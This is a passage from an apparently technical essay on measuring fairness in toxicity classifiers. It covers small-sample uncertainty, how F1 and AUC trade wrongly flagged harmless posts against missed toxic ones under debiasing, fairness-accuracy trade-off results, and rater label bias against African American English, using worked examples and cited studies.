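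Estimates for rarer identities rest on far fewer comments. In Civil Comments, 1,291 of the comments labelled for identity mention heterosexual people, and about 294 of those are toxic. A researcher who sets aside a tenth for testing has about 29 toxic comments. If the classifier misses 6, the FNR is 21%, with a 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples, of about 10% to 38%. Each missed comment adds 3.4 percentage points to the FNR, and moving one toxic comment from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers BNSP AUC by 0.034.

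Noise also biases sums of absolute gaps upwards, because chance differences don't cancel. If a classifier has the same true FPR of 5% for each of 50 terms and is tested on 100 harmless posts per term, random variation alone gives an expected FPED of about 0.87. With 1,000 posts per term, the expected FPED is about 0.28. A team could therefore appear to reduce bias just by collecting a larger test set.

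Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, shows how to put a confidence interval around a gap when only a small sample has labels. The interval widens as the sample shrinks and as the group's share of the population falls. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that leaving out intervals can lead evaluators to mistake chance variation in small groups for bias and to overlook small but real gaps in large ones. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) covers groups such as black women or gay Muslims, whose samples are even smaller, and recommends building the uncertainty into the measure. Its experiments show that measures based on hypothesis tests encourage developers to gather more data.

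A significance test alone is not enough, because it doesn't show how large a gap is. Czarnowska and colleagues tested a three-class sentiment classifier on sentences naming different countries. The gaps they measured were among the smallest in their study, yet the test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴. The gaps were almost certainly real but possibly too small to matter.

A useful report therefore gives, for each group, the number of toxic and harmless posts, the gap, and an interval for the gap. For the AUC measures, researchers can get the interval by bootstrapping. They draw posts at random with replacement from each of the four sets, recompute the measure, repeat this about a thousand times, and report the middle 95% of the results. To compare two classifiers, they should use the same draws for both and report an interval for the difference, since the two make many of the same mistakes.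 These intervals still leave out variation from training, which is why Dixon and colleagues trained each of their models ten times.

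## Why a fairer classifier can score lower even when the labels are right

Even when every label in the test set is correct, a developer who wants a classifier to flag fewer harmless posts about one group will usually have to let through more of the toxic posts about that group. F1 and AUC each give these two changes an implicit weight, and the score falls if the additional missed posts outweigh the reduction in wrongly flagged ones. The weights depend on the make-up of the test set and, for F1, on how good the classifier already is. They don't reflect how much harm a deleted post or a missed attack does.

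### The exchange rate in F1

A classifier can't change the number of toxic posts in a test set, *P*, which is the sum of the true positives and the false negatives. The formula for F1 therefore simplifies to

F1 = 2TP / (TP + FP + *P*).

Now let a debiasing step remove *b* false positives and lose *a* true positives. The new F1 is 2(TP − *a*) / (TP + FP + *P* − *a* − *b*), and some algebra shows that it is higher than the old one only if

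*b*/*a* > 2/F1 − 1.

The running example has an F1 of 0.697, so the right-hand side is 1.87. To keep its F1 from falling, the classifier must stop wrongly flagging at least 1.87 harmless comments for each extra toxic comment it misses. That minimum is 1.2 at an F1 of 0.9, 3 at 0.5 and 9 at 0.2, so a weaker classifier has to clear many more harmless comments per missed toxic one before debiasing raises its F1.

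Suppose the developer raises the threshold for only the 500 subgroup comments until the subgroup's FPR matches the background's 4%. The classifier now wrongly flags 14 harmless subgroup comments instead of 70, which spares 56. Suppose also that recall on the subgroup falls from 90% to 54%, so the classifier catches 81 of the 150 toxic subgroup comments instead of 135 and misses 54 more. It spares 1.04 harmless comments for each additional toxic comment it misses, less than the 1.87 needed to keep F1 from falling, so F1 drops from 0.697 to 0.679. Offsetting the 54 additional misses would require sparing 101 harmless comments, but the classifier wrongly flagged only 70 in the subgroup before the change.

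The 54% is an assumption, and a milder assumption gives a smaller loss. If the scores of toxic and harmless subgroup comments followed bell curves of equal width, recall would fall only to about 64%, and F1 would be 0.691. F1 would rise only if recall on the subgroup stayed above 70%.

Closing the FPR gap reduces FPED from 0.154 to 0. But the classifier now misses 46% of the toxic comments about the subgroup, compared with 20% in the background, and FNED rises from 0.081 to 0.211. Since the labels are correct, the 54 extra misses are real toxic comments, many of them presumably aimed at the people the change was supposed to help. A paper that reported only FPED and F1 would describe a fairness gain with a two-point drop in F1, and would omit the increase in missed toxic comments about the subgroup.

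### The threshold that maximises F1

Accuracy rises slightly in this example, from 94.31% to 94.33%, because the classifier corrects 56 of its earlier errors but makes 54 new ones. The same change lowers F1 because accuracy and F1 are highest at different thresholds.

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that if scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. Suppose a classifier stops flagging a batch of posts that each have a probability *s* of being toxic. On average, it spares (1 − *s*)/*s* harmless posts for each additional toxic post it misses. F1 rises if this ratio exceeds 2/F1 − 1, which happens exactly when *s* is below F1/2.

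If 0.697 were the best F1 the running classifier could reach, its F1-optimal threshold would be 0.35, while the threshold for the highest accuracy is 0.5. Of the 110 comments that the developer's change stopped flagging, 54 (49%) were toxic. Because 49% is between the two thresholds, dropping the flags raised accuracy and lowered F1.

For calibrated scores, the F1-optimal threshold is half the best achievable F1, so it never exceeds 0.5. A developer who tunes for F1 will therefore normally flag some posts that are more likely harmless than toxic. If the best achievable F1 were 0.2, the threshold would be 0.1, and nine in ten posts right at the cut-off would be harmless. This most harms groups with many posts scoring between the threshold and 0.5. Once a developer has tuned a calibrated classifier this way, changing one group's threshold can't raise F1 and may lower it.

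Lipton and colleagues' result also covers scores that are not probabilities. The classifier with the highest F1 flags a post when the odds that it is toxic are at least the Jaccard index, TP/(TP + FP + FN). In the running example this is 655/1,224 = 0.535, the reciprocal of the 1.87 found above. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the half-F1 rule by calculus. It also shows that a related score, half the product of precision and recall, is highest when the threshold on the probability of being toxic is half the precision, so this score has a low optimal threshold too.

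In ordinary cost-sensitive decisions, the threshold depends on how bad someone judges each kind of error to be. With F1, the threshold depends on the rest of the test set. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% chance of being positive. If it is the most probable item in its batch, flagging it maximises expected F1. In a large batch where every other item has a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the same item is not flagged.

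For a calibrated model, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1, and this can determine how the model treats a whole group. Suppose a model can't tell toxic from harmless comments within a subgroup, so it scores all 500 of the subgroup's comments at the base rate, 0.30. If the best F1 is 0.70, the threshold is 0.35 and the model flags none of them. If the best F1 is 0.58, the threshold is 0.29 and it flags them all, even though the comments are the same.

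### The exchange rate in AUC

AUC has no threshold, but it has an exchange rate too. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, define the cross-group AUC, or xAUC, of groups *a* and *b* as the probability that a random positive from *a* scores higher than a random negative from *b*. In a toxicity classifier the positives are toxic posts. BNSP AUC is then xAUC(subgroup, background), and BPSN AUC is xAUC. Kallus and Zhou prove that

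AUC = Σ P(group *a* | toxic) × P(group *b* | harmless) × xAUC(*a*, *b*),

summed over all pairs of groups, where xAUC(*a*, *a*) is the ordinary AUC within a group. As with pinned AUC, each weight is a share of the toxic-harmless pairs. The running example has 800 × 9,200 = 7.36 million pairs:

| AUC | Toxic × harmless comments | Pairs | Weight in overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 650 × 8,850 | 5,752,500 | 78.2% |
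| BNSP | 150 × 8,850 | 1,327,500 | 18.0% |
| BPSN | 650 × 350 | 227,500 | 3.1% |
| Subgroup | 150 × 350 | 52,500 | 0.7% |

BPSN AUC, which falls when harmless subgroup comments score too high, has a weight of 3.1%. BNSP AUC, which falls when toxic subgroup comments score too low, has 5.8 times that weight. The ratio of the two weights equals the odds that a subgroup comment is toxic (150/350) divided by the odds for a background comment (650/8,850). If toxic comments made up the same share of both groups, the two weights would be equal.

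Suppose debiasing raises BPSN AUC from 0.78 to 0.88, lowers BNSP AUC from 0.95 to 0.83 and leaves the other two alone. Overall AUC changes by

0.031 × 0.10 − 0.180 × 0.12 = −0.019.

The gain in BPSN AUC would have offset a fall of only 0.017 in BNSP AUC, and even a perfect BPSN AUC of 1 would have offset a fall of only 0.038.

In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) measured similar changes on Civil Comments after giving more weight to rare groups in training. For comments mentioning white people, BPSN AUC rose from 0.780 to 0.884 and BNSP AUC fell from 0.948 to 0.830. Overall AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.926, but that drop also includes changes for seven other identities and the background, so it doesn't test the arithmetic above. Subgroup AUC stayed the same, though, which suggests that the new model mostly moved identity comments down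 the ranking without getting better at telling toxic ones from harmless ones.

The weight of BNSP AUC relative to BPSN AUC in overall AUC differs between identities in the same dataset. In Civil Comments, 28.4% of the comments about gay and lesbian people are toxic, compared with 8% of the whole dataset, so BNSP AUC would have about 4.6 times the weight of BPSN AUC. For comments about women, of which 13.7% are toxic, the ratio would be about 1.8. The same shift in scores can therefore lower overall AUC more for one identity than for another, and the size of the drop also depends on how the dataset's builders searched for toxic posts.

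### The first part of a correction can be free

The simplest debiasing step lowers all of a subgroup's scores while keeping their order. The AUCs within the subgroup and within the background stay the same, BPSN AUC rises or stays level, and BNSP AUC falls or stays level. Overall AUC can rise or fall, depending on how far off the scores were beforehand.

In the earlier example of seven comments, the toxic comment about gay people scores 0.9 and the harmless one scores 0.6. Multiplying both scores by 0.6 gives 0.54 and 0.36. The lowest toxic score is then 0.4 and the highest harmless score is 0.36, so AUC rises from 0.917 to 1. Multiplying the original scores by 0.3 instead gives 0.27 and 0.18. The toxic comment about gay people then ranks below a harmless background comment at 0.3, and AUC is 0.917 again.

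Kallus and Zhou note that ranking by the true probability of a positive outcome gives the best possible ranking of positives above negatives. Lowering a subgroup's inflated scores raises AUC until the scores match the true probabilities, and lowering them further reduces it. When the scores match, BPSN AUC tends to be below BNSP AUC for a group with a higher base rate, because more of its harmless posts are borderline. A developer who requires the two to be equal must then lower the subgroup's scores further, which reduces AUC. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020) lists this equality among the standard fairness constraints on rankings.

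How much equality costs is an empirical matter. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on the COMPAS data that looked even-handed within each race, with AUCs of 0.737 for black and 0.701 for white defendants. Across races, it ranked a black defendant who had not reoffended above a white one who had committed a violent crime only 60.4% of the time. With the races reversed the figure was 81.3%. They then passed one group's scores through an S-shaped curve that kept their order, and adjusted it until the two xAUCs nearly matched. They did the same on three other datasets:

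| Dataset | Overall AUC before | Overall AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.743 | 0.730 |
| German credit | 0.798 | 0.779 |
| Adult (US incomes) | 0.905 | 0.902 |
| Framingham (heart disease) | 0.771 | 0.772 |

The loss ranged from zero to 0.019. Kallus and Zhou meant the exercise to show how much distortion equality would require, and they offer xAUC as a diagnostic. They also point out that when base rates differ, calling an xAUC gap unfair assumes that randomly chosen harmless members of each group should face similar risks of being misranked.

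*Minimax AUC Fairness* (2022) proposes raising the lowest of the within-group and cross-group AUCs, and argues that this needn't sacrifice much overall AUC. The decomposition partly supports this, because all its weights are positive, so raising one AUC without lowering another must raise the total. But shifting a subgroup's scores can't keep raising one AUC without lowering another, because it moves BPSN and BNSP AUC in opposite directions.

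### When a fairness constraint must cost accuracy

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked out in general when a fairness requirement makes the best possible classifier less accurate. Let η(*x*) be the true probability that post *x* is toxic given its text, and η̄(*x*) the probability that it belongs to the subgroup. Without a fairness requirement, the best rule flags a post when η(*x*) is above a cut-off *c*, which reflects how costly each kind of error is. If the rule must also flag the two groups at similar rates, the best one flags a post when

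η(*x*) − λ(η̄(*x*) − *c̄*) > *c*,

where *c̄* is a constant and λ sets how strongly fairness counts. The rule raises the bar for posts that probably belong to the subgroup. If the text reveals the group, η̄ is always 0 or 1, and the rule reduces to one threshold per group. That is the form of the developer's change in the running example.

The cost of the requirement is the average, over all posts, of

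|η(*x*) − *c*| if the requirement reverses the decision on post *x*, and 0 if it doesn't.

With *c* = 0.5, reversing the decision on a post that is 55% likely to be toxic adds 0.05 to the sum, and reversing it on one that is 95% likely adds 0.45. A small correction therefore causes little loss if it affects only doubtful posts. When Menon and Williamson measure the gap between groups as a difference, the loss curve is convex, so each further step towards equality adds at least as much loss as the last. They also show that the loss is zero as long as the best unconstrained classifier already meets the fairness requirement, which happens more easily when the features that predict toxicity contain little information about the group.

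The result applies only to the best possible classifiers given exact knowledge of the probabilities, not to models trained on a limited sample. It covers one yes-or-no group attribute and two kinds of fairness (equal flagging rates and equal recall). Swapping the labels turns equal recall into equal false positive rates. The result measures performance as a weighted sum of false positives and false negatives with fixed weights, a form that includes accuracy but not F1. Menon and Williamson left AUC for future work.

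Unequal base rates aren't necessary for a trade-off. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, trace it to one group's positives and negatives being harder to tell apart. In their example the scores of one group's negatives centre on 0 and those of its positives on 4. For the other group the centres are 1 and 4. All the curves have the same width, and half of each group is positive. The best cut-offs are 2 and 2.5, which miss 2.3% and 6.7% of the positives. There are two simple ways to make the miss rates equal:

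- Raise the first group's cut-off to 2.5. Its overall error rate goes up from 2.3% to 3.7%, and the second group gains nothing.
- Lower the second group's cut-off to 2. It now misses only 2.3% of positives, but its FPR jumps to 15.9% and its overall error rate rises from 6.7% to 9.1%.

Moving cut-offs cannot avoid such a loss, but more informative features can reduce it. Dutta and colleagues prove that an extra feature makes a group's classes easier to separate exactly when it provides information about the label that the existing features do not. In the example, adding a second feature whose averages for the harder group's two classes differ by one unit would cut that group's lowest possible error rate from 6.7% to 5.7%.

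Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, reach a related conclusion for classifiers whose input reveals the group, as the text of a post reveals its target group. If such a classifier makes the best possible use of its input, the worse-off group's error is as low as it can be, however the designer weighs fairness against accuracy. That choice affects only the other group's error. In the running example, the classifier misclassifies 17.0% of subgroup comments and 5.1% of background comments, and the higher subgroup threshold lowers the subgroup error to 16.6%. If 16.6% were the minimum, the gap in total error could narrow further only if the classifier made more mistakes on background comments.

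### When both scores can rise

All these results start from a classifier that already uses its input as well as possible, which toxicity classifiers that give "I am a gay man" a high score do not. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error rate into three parts: noise, which no model can remove given the available features; bias, from a model that is too rigid to fit the group; and variance, from having too little training data. If the noise differs between groups, closing the gap requires more information or extra bias or variance. Chen and colleagues conclude that trading accuracy for fairness makes sense only if the model is close to the best possible and no other useful features are available. Otherwise, collecting data or changing the model may improve both.

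A classifier that uses the word "gay" as a shortcut fails this test. The rest of the sentence usually settles whether a comment is toxic, so the missing information is already in the text. Suppose a new model reads the context well enough to bring the subgroup's FPR down to 4% while keeping its recall at 80%. Both rates then match the background's, as equalised odds requires:

| Version of the running classifier | Subgroup FPR | Subgroup recall | True positives | False positives | F1 | Accuracy |
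|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 90% | 655 | 424 | 0.697 | 94.3% |
| Higher threshold for the subgroup | 4% | 54% | 601 | 368 | 0.679 | 94.3% |
| Better use of context | 4% | 80% | 640 | 368 | 0.708 | 94.7% |

The new model wrongly flags 56 fewer harmless comments than the original but misses 15 more toxic ones. That is about 3.7 fewer false positives for each additional miss, well above the 1.87 needed to raise F1. Its F1 is therefore higher, and it is fairer by every error-rate measure. The two debiased versions have the same FPR for the subgroup, so FPR alone does not distinguish them.

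This improvement would barely change overall AUC. If BPSN AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.88 and BNSP AUC stayed at 0.95, overall AUC would rise by 0.003. In the earlier calculation, the shift that also lowered BNSP AUC reduced overall AUC by 0.019. A team that picked its model by overall AUC would avoid the bad correction, but it could easily miss the good one among random differences between training runs.

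*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) describes one way to make a model rely more on context. An explanation algorithm estimates how much each identity word contributes to a prediction regardless of the words around it, and training penalises that contribution. The trained models relied less on identity words and more on dehumanising and insulting language. The *Reproducibility Report* (2021) on this work describes a much lower false positive rate on news articles that mention groups. Those articles were presumed harmless, so they don't show how many attacks the penalised models missed.

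Deleting identity words, a cruder method, can hurt accuracy even if the words add no information about the label. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this with a small regression. The target is 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, and a shortcut feature *s* equals *z*₁ + α*z*₂. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0. Without the shortcut, the model learns 2*z*₁ and nothing about *z*₂. With it, the model can fit the example using smaller weights, as *z*₁ + *s*, which equals 2*z*₁ + α*z*₂. The shortcut therefore gives *z*₂ a weight of α, which is more accurate than a weight of zero if α is between 0 and 4. In a toxicity classifier, an identity word could be a proxy for abusive phrases that are rare in the training data.

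Khani and Liang also trained a simple classifier on 500 Wikipedia comments containing any of 17 identity terms, then replaced the terms with a neutral token. Accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. The largest accuracy gap between identities fell from 20.5 points to 1.8 on harmless comments, and from 70.1 to 28.4 on toxic ones. Accuracy changed most for comments with the word "gay", rising by 19 points on the harmless ones and falling by 40 on the toxic ones. This result is close to the higher-threshold row of the table. Replacing the word removed the unfair signal, but the model did not learn to recognise abuse by other means.

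The original model's accuracy dropped to 74.9% when Khani and Liang gave each comment the identity word most likely to cause a mistake. They recovered some of the word-blind model's lost accuracy, bringing it to 89.6%, by also training it on extra comments labeled by the original model. Five hundred comments is a very small training set, and in their image experiments the loss from removing a shortcut shrank as the training data grew. They also attributed part of the loss on toxic comments to biased annotations, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect they proved.

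*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that even when some rule makes no errors on any group, no learner can reliably reach a low disparity from a finite sample, because the sample may contain too little information about a small group. This is a worst-case result, and toxicity data may not be that unfavourable, though some groups appear very rarely, as "transgender" did in the Wikipedia comments. According to *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, researchers have improved accuracy and fairness together on a variety of tasks by collecting more data or correcting for bias in their existing data.

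## When the test labels are themselves biased

If raters marked some harmless posts by one group as toxic, and the test set contains those posts, a classifier that correctly labels them harmless gets a lower F1 than an otherwise identical one that repeats the raters' mistake. Part of the apparent drop in F1 after debiasing would then come from errors in the labels.

This argument holds only if raters err more often against one group than another, which is what label bias means, and the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels. The best evidence on the first condition concerns African American English (AAE), a variety of English common among black Americans but not exclusive to them. The groups in this case are the people who write the text rather than the people it targets.

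### How raters treat African American English

Speakers of AAE understand "I saw his ass yesterday" as a harmless way of saying "I saw him yesterday". Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 0.95 and the second 0.06, according to Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. To find out whether human labels are biased in the same way, they estimated the dialect of every tweet in the Davidson dataset and in a dataset of about 100,000 tweets that Founta and colleagues released in 2018. They used a statistical model that other researchers had built by matching the words in 60 million tweets with census data on the places people sent them from.

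The probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated at 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the Davidson tweets and at 0.35 with the "abusive" label in the Founta tweets. Its correlation with the Davidson "hate speech" label was −0.06. The link between label and dialect therefore depends on how researchers merge Davidson's three classes. The correlation is 0.41 if they merge "hate speech" with "offensive", but the labels are almost unrelated to dialect if they merge "offensive" with "neither".

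Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset. The Davidson classifier labeled 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, the variety that the dialect model associates with white users. The Founta classifier wrongly labeled 26.0% of AAE tweets abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned tweets. The raters had not marked these tweets as offensive or abusive, so the classifiers amplified any bias in the labels.

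Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They then ran all five classifiers on 1.1 million "black-aligned" and 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets, written by users whose language a dialect model placed firmly in one group.

| Training dataset and class | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
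|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson, offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Founta, hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta, abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Golbeck, harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem, sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |

Feminist and anti-racism activists had labelled the Waseem tweets, so knowing a lot about abuse did not protect raters from the pattern.

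Some of the gap comes from vocabulary. The reclaimed spelling of the n-word, ending in "-a", appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing that word, the classifier trained on the Davidson tweets classified 57.8% of the black-aligned ones and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech, reversing the gap. Other gaps remained in similar comparisons. Among tweets containing a common sexist slur, the Founta classifier classified 7.4% of the black-aligned ones and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones as hateful.

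None of this proves that raters were wrong. The tweets in the 2019 audit had no toxicity labels, so the table shows how often the classifiers flagged each group but not how often they made mistakes. Sap and colleagues assume that tweets are, on average, equally toxic across dialects, and they say that checking this would take deep knowledge of each community's norms.

### Telling raters the dialect

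Sap and colleagues tested raters' judgement more directly in an experiment on 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. Crowd workers said whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. Each tweet got five ratings per condition.

When workers were not told the likely dialect or race, they marked AAE tweets as possibly offensive to someone in 42.5% of ratings. The share fell to 33.1% when they knew the likely dialect and 30.1% when they knew the likely race. The share of ratings in which workers were personally offended fell from 26.9% to 18.0% when they knew the likely race. It fell to 23.2% when they knew the likely dialect, but that drop was not statistically significant.

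In addition to the dialect, however, the workers in the two informed groups were told that speakers of AAE consider the reclaimed n-word and the suffix "-ass" harmless, so some may simply have applied that rule. Others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and about three quarters of the workers were white. Still, the experiment shows that labels on the same tweets can shift by about a quarter when raters are given information the original raters never had.

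### Dialect as a stand-in for race

Both studies use dialect as a proxy for race because Twitter profiles rarely state it. Many black Americans do not write in AAE, or do so only with some audiences, and some people who write in it are not black. The dialect model may also classify a tweet as AAE because of the same words that raters associate with abuse. Sap and colleagues checked for this by taking each word in turn and dropping the tweets that contained it, and nearly all their correlations held. The exception was the correlation between AAE and the "hateful" label in the Founta tweets, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they dropped tweets containing the reclaimed n-word and its plural.

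A second collection contains 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 people who reported their race in a survey. The AAE estimate had a correlation of only 0.21 with being African American. The Davidson classifier gave the "offensive" class an average probability of 20.0% on tweets by African American authors and 13.5% on tweets by white authors. In the other collection, where tweets were sorted by dialect, the corresponding figures were 38.7% and 18.5%. The gap therefore remains when authors are grouped by self-reported race, but it is smaller than the gap between dialects.

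*Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech* (Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2025) counts both hateful and offensive tweets in the Davidson dataset as toxic, and reports that 96% of the tweets in AAE carry a toxic label, compared with 75% of the others. The 21-point difference should not all be attributed to label bias, because some of the search terms used to build the dataset are common in AAE, so the search collected an unrepresentative sample of AAE before any rater saw it.

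### How a correct decision lowers the score

The second condition, that the test labels repeat the errors, holds almost automatically because researchers usually label one collection of posts, train on most of it and test on the rest. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, complain that many papers name label bias as a cause of unfairness but don't account for it when measuring accuracy.

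Suppose the subgroup in the running test set of 10,000 comments is now 500 posts written in AAE, of which raters labelled 150 toxic. The raters misread 50 of those 150, which are harmless, and every other label is right. The original classifier was trained on labels from the same raters, so it flags 45 of the 50 misread posts, along with 90 of the 100 that are toxic. A debiased version flags only 5 of the 50 misread posts and otherwise makes the same decisions.

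| | Original, raters' labels | Debiased, raters' labels | Original, true labels | Debiased, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.697 | 0.669 | 0.667 | 0.682 |
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 93.9% | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| Subgroup FPR | 20.0% | 20.0% | 28.8% | 18.8% |
| Subgroup recall | 90.0% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Debiasing corrected 40 decisions, which raises F1 by one and a half points against the true labels but lowers it by nearly three against the raters' labels. Even a perfect classifier would have an F1 of only 0.968 on the raters' labels, because the 50 harmless posts that the raters labeled hateful would count as misses.

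Biased labels also distort the fairness measures. Measured with the raters' labels, the subgroup's FPR does not change, because the 40 posts that the debiased classifier no longer flags are not labeled harmless. The subgroup's recall drops to 63%, well below the background's 80%, so the debiased classifier seems to protect people less well from toxic posts in AAE. BNSP AUC would fall for the same reason. These scores would be the same if the raters had been right about all 50 posts, but then the first two columns would be correct and the "debiased" classifier would have let through 40 more toxic posts.

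### When a fairness constraint recovers the right classifier

If labels are biased against one group, requiring a classifier to treat groups alike might undo some of the damage. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives conditions under which this requirement undoes all of the damage. In the paper's hiring example, raters wrongly reject some qualified members of a disadvantaged group. In the toxicity version, the labels are swapped, and raters wrongly mark a random share ν of one group's harmless posts as toxic. Both groups have the same base rate, and even the best possible classifier is wrong on a share η of the posts in each.

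If η = 0.1 and ν = 0.6, 90% of the subgroup posts that the best classifier would leave up are harmless, but only 36% still have a harmless label. A model that follows the majority of labels will flag all of these posts, and therefore every post by the group.

Now require the model to have the same FPR for both groups, measured on the same bad labels. Flagging every subgroup post gives that group an FPR of 100%, so the model would have to flag everyone else's harmless posts as well. That causes a huge number of errors on the larger group, whose labels are sound. The right classifier still satisfies the rule, because random mislabelling removes harmless posts evenly and leaves the flagged share of the rest unchanged. Blum and Stangl prove that the constrained model recovers the right classifier if

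(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0,

where *r* is the subgroup's share of the data. With *r* = 0.25 the left side is 0.53. For a subgroup of a quarter or less and η below one third, the condition holds for any ν below 1.

Equalised odds does not work here because it requires equal recall as well as equal FPR, and the mislabelled posts make a correct classifier appear to miss toxic posts by the subgroup. A developer who suspects this kind of label bias should therefore constrain only the FPR.

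The result is limited for hate speech because it assumes equal base rates across dialects, which nobody has established, and random mislabelling, whereas raters who misread AAE tend to misread particular words. In the worked example, the original classifier had learned which harmless posts the raters mislabelled, so its FPR was 20.0% on the raters' labels but 28.8% on the true labels. A constraint on the measured rate would then correct too little.

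*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the proof to any data distribution, provided that the most accurate classifier on the true data already satisfies the fairness rule and is robust. It is therefore useful to ask whether the groups would be alike in the way the rule requires if the dataset were perfectly labelled.

Wick and colleagues simulated datasets with both true and biased labels. They also used the COMPAS data, treating its recidivism outcomes as true and adding bias to them. They trained ordinary classifiers on the biased labels, along with three kinds of fair classifiers that aim for equal flagging rates across groups. When they made base rates equal across groups, the fair classifiers sometimes had a lower F1 than the ordinary one on the biased labels. On the true labels, the fair classifiers had a higher F1, and their lead grew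 with the amount of label bias. When Wick and colleagues kept the unequal base rates of COMPAS, the fair classifiers did worse than the ordinary one on the true labels until the label bias was large.

On NeurIPS's review page for *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), a reviewer objected that every experiment used synthetic data and that one method assumes its unlabelled data is fair. Synthetic data is hard to avoid here, because researchers can't score a classifier on true labels they don't have. As a result, the study shows what label bias would do but not how much of it real datasets contain.

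Dutta and colleagues go further and prove that whenever a fair classifier loses accuracy on the given data, there are "ideal" data on which it is both fair and as accurate as possible. In their two-group example, lowering the harder group's cut-off to 2 raised that group's error rate to 9.1%. If the group's negatives had the same average score as the other group's, that cut-off would be the best one and the error rate would be 2.3%. But this reasoning is nearly circular, because it removes the difference between the groups by assumption. The theorem does not show that the ideal data describe the world, and Dutta and colleagues note that more than one ideal dataset may fit. They also assume that the observed labels are correct and locate the bias in the features, so their result supports the label-bias argument only by analogy.

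### Rewarding over-flagging

Label bias most distorts the fairness measures that reward agreement with the labels. In the Davidson data, a program that flagged every AAE tweet would have 96% accuracy, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.98 on those tweets, but its FPR would also be 100%. Sap and colleagues' Davidson classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets than on white-aligned ones (94.3% against 87.5%), so by the standard of equal accuracy it was slightly unfair to writers of white-aligned English. Yet it wrongly called non-offensive AAE tweets offensive five times as often as non-offensive white-aligned ones.

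Gupta and colleagues report the opposite gap for a different model trained on the same tweets, with two classes instead of three: 90.4% accuracy for white authors and 84.5% for African American ones, again inferred from dialect. They designed a training method to close such gaps and treated correcting the labels as out of scope. If 96% of the AAE tweets in their test data had a toxic label, at most 4% could be false positives, so at least 11.5% were tweets labelled toxic that the model did not flag. Raising its accuracy on AAE to 90.4% would then mean flagging more AAE tweets. Whether that is fairer depends on whether the raters labelled those tweets correctly.

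Measures that need no toxicity labels avoid the raters' errors but rely on other assumptions. Sap and colleagues, for example, compared how often a classifier flags black and white authors. Treating any difference as bias assumes that the two groups post toxic content equally often.

### Relabelling compared with debiasing

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared correcting the training labels with methods that leave them alone. They used about 86,000 of the Founta tweets and found many labelling errors when they read through the test set. In all three errors they print, a model trained only on the easiest-to-fit tweets agreed with the raters, as one would expect if models pick up raters' habits.

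To correct the labels, the researchers reasoned that a tweet in African American English (AAE) and its translation into white-aligned English should have the same label. They had the language model GPT-3 translate the AAE tweets, using four example translations as a guide. If raters had called a tweet toxic but a classifier judged its translation harmless, they changed the label to harmless. They changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets, or 12%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84%.

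They compared the resulting model with one trained to ignore dialect and with one trained on only the third of the tweets that were hardest for an earlier model. They also ran every model on tweets by users who had reported their race.

| Training data or method | F1 | FPR on AAE tweets | Gap in flagging, African American minus white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 92.3 | 16.8% | 5.4 points |
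| Training to ignore dialect | 92.3 | 16.1% | 5.1 points |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 92.6 | 13.7% | 5.3 points |
| Corrected labels | 91.6 | 12.7% | 3.7 points |

Correcting the labels shrank both gaps the most but gave the lowest F1 in the table. The model trained on the hardest tweets had a better F1 and a lower FPR on the labelled tweets, a rare combination, but it flagged African American authors almost as disproportionately as before.

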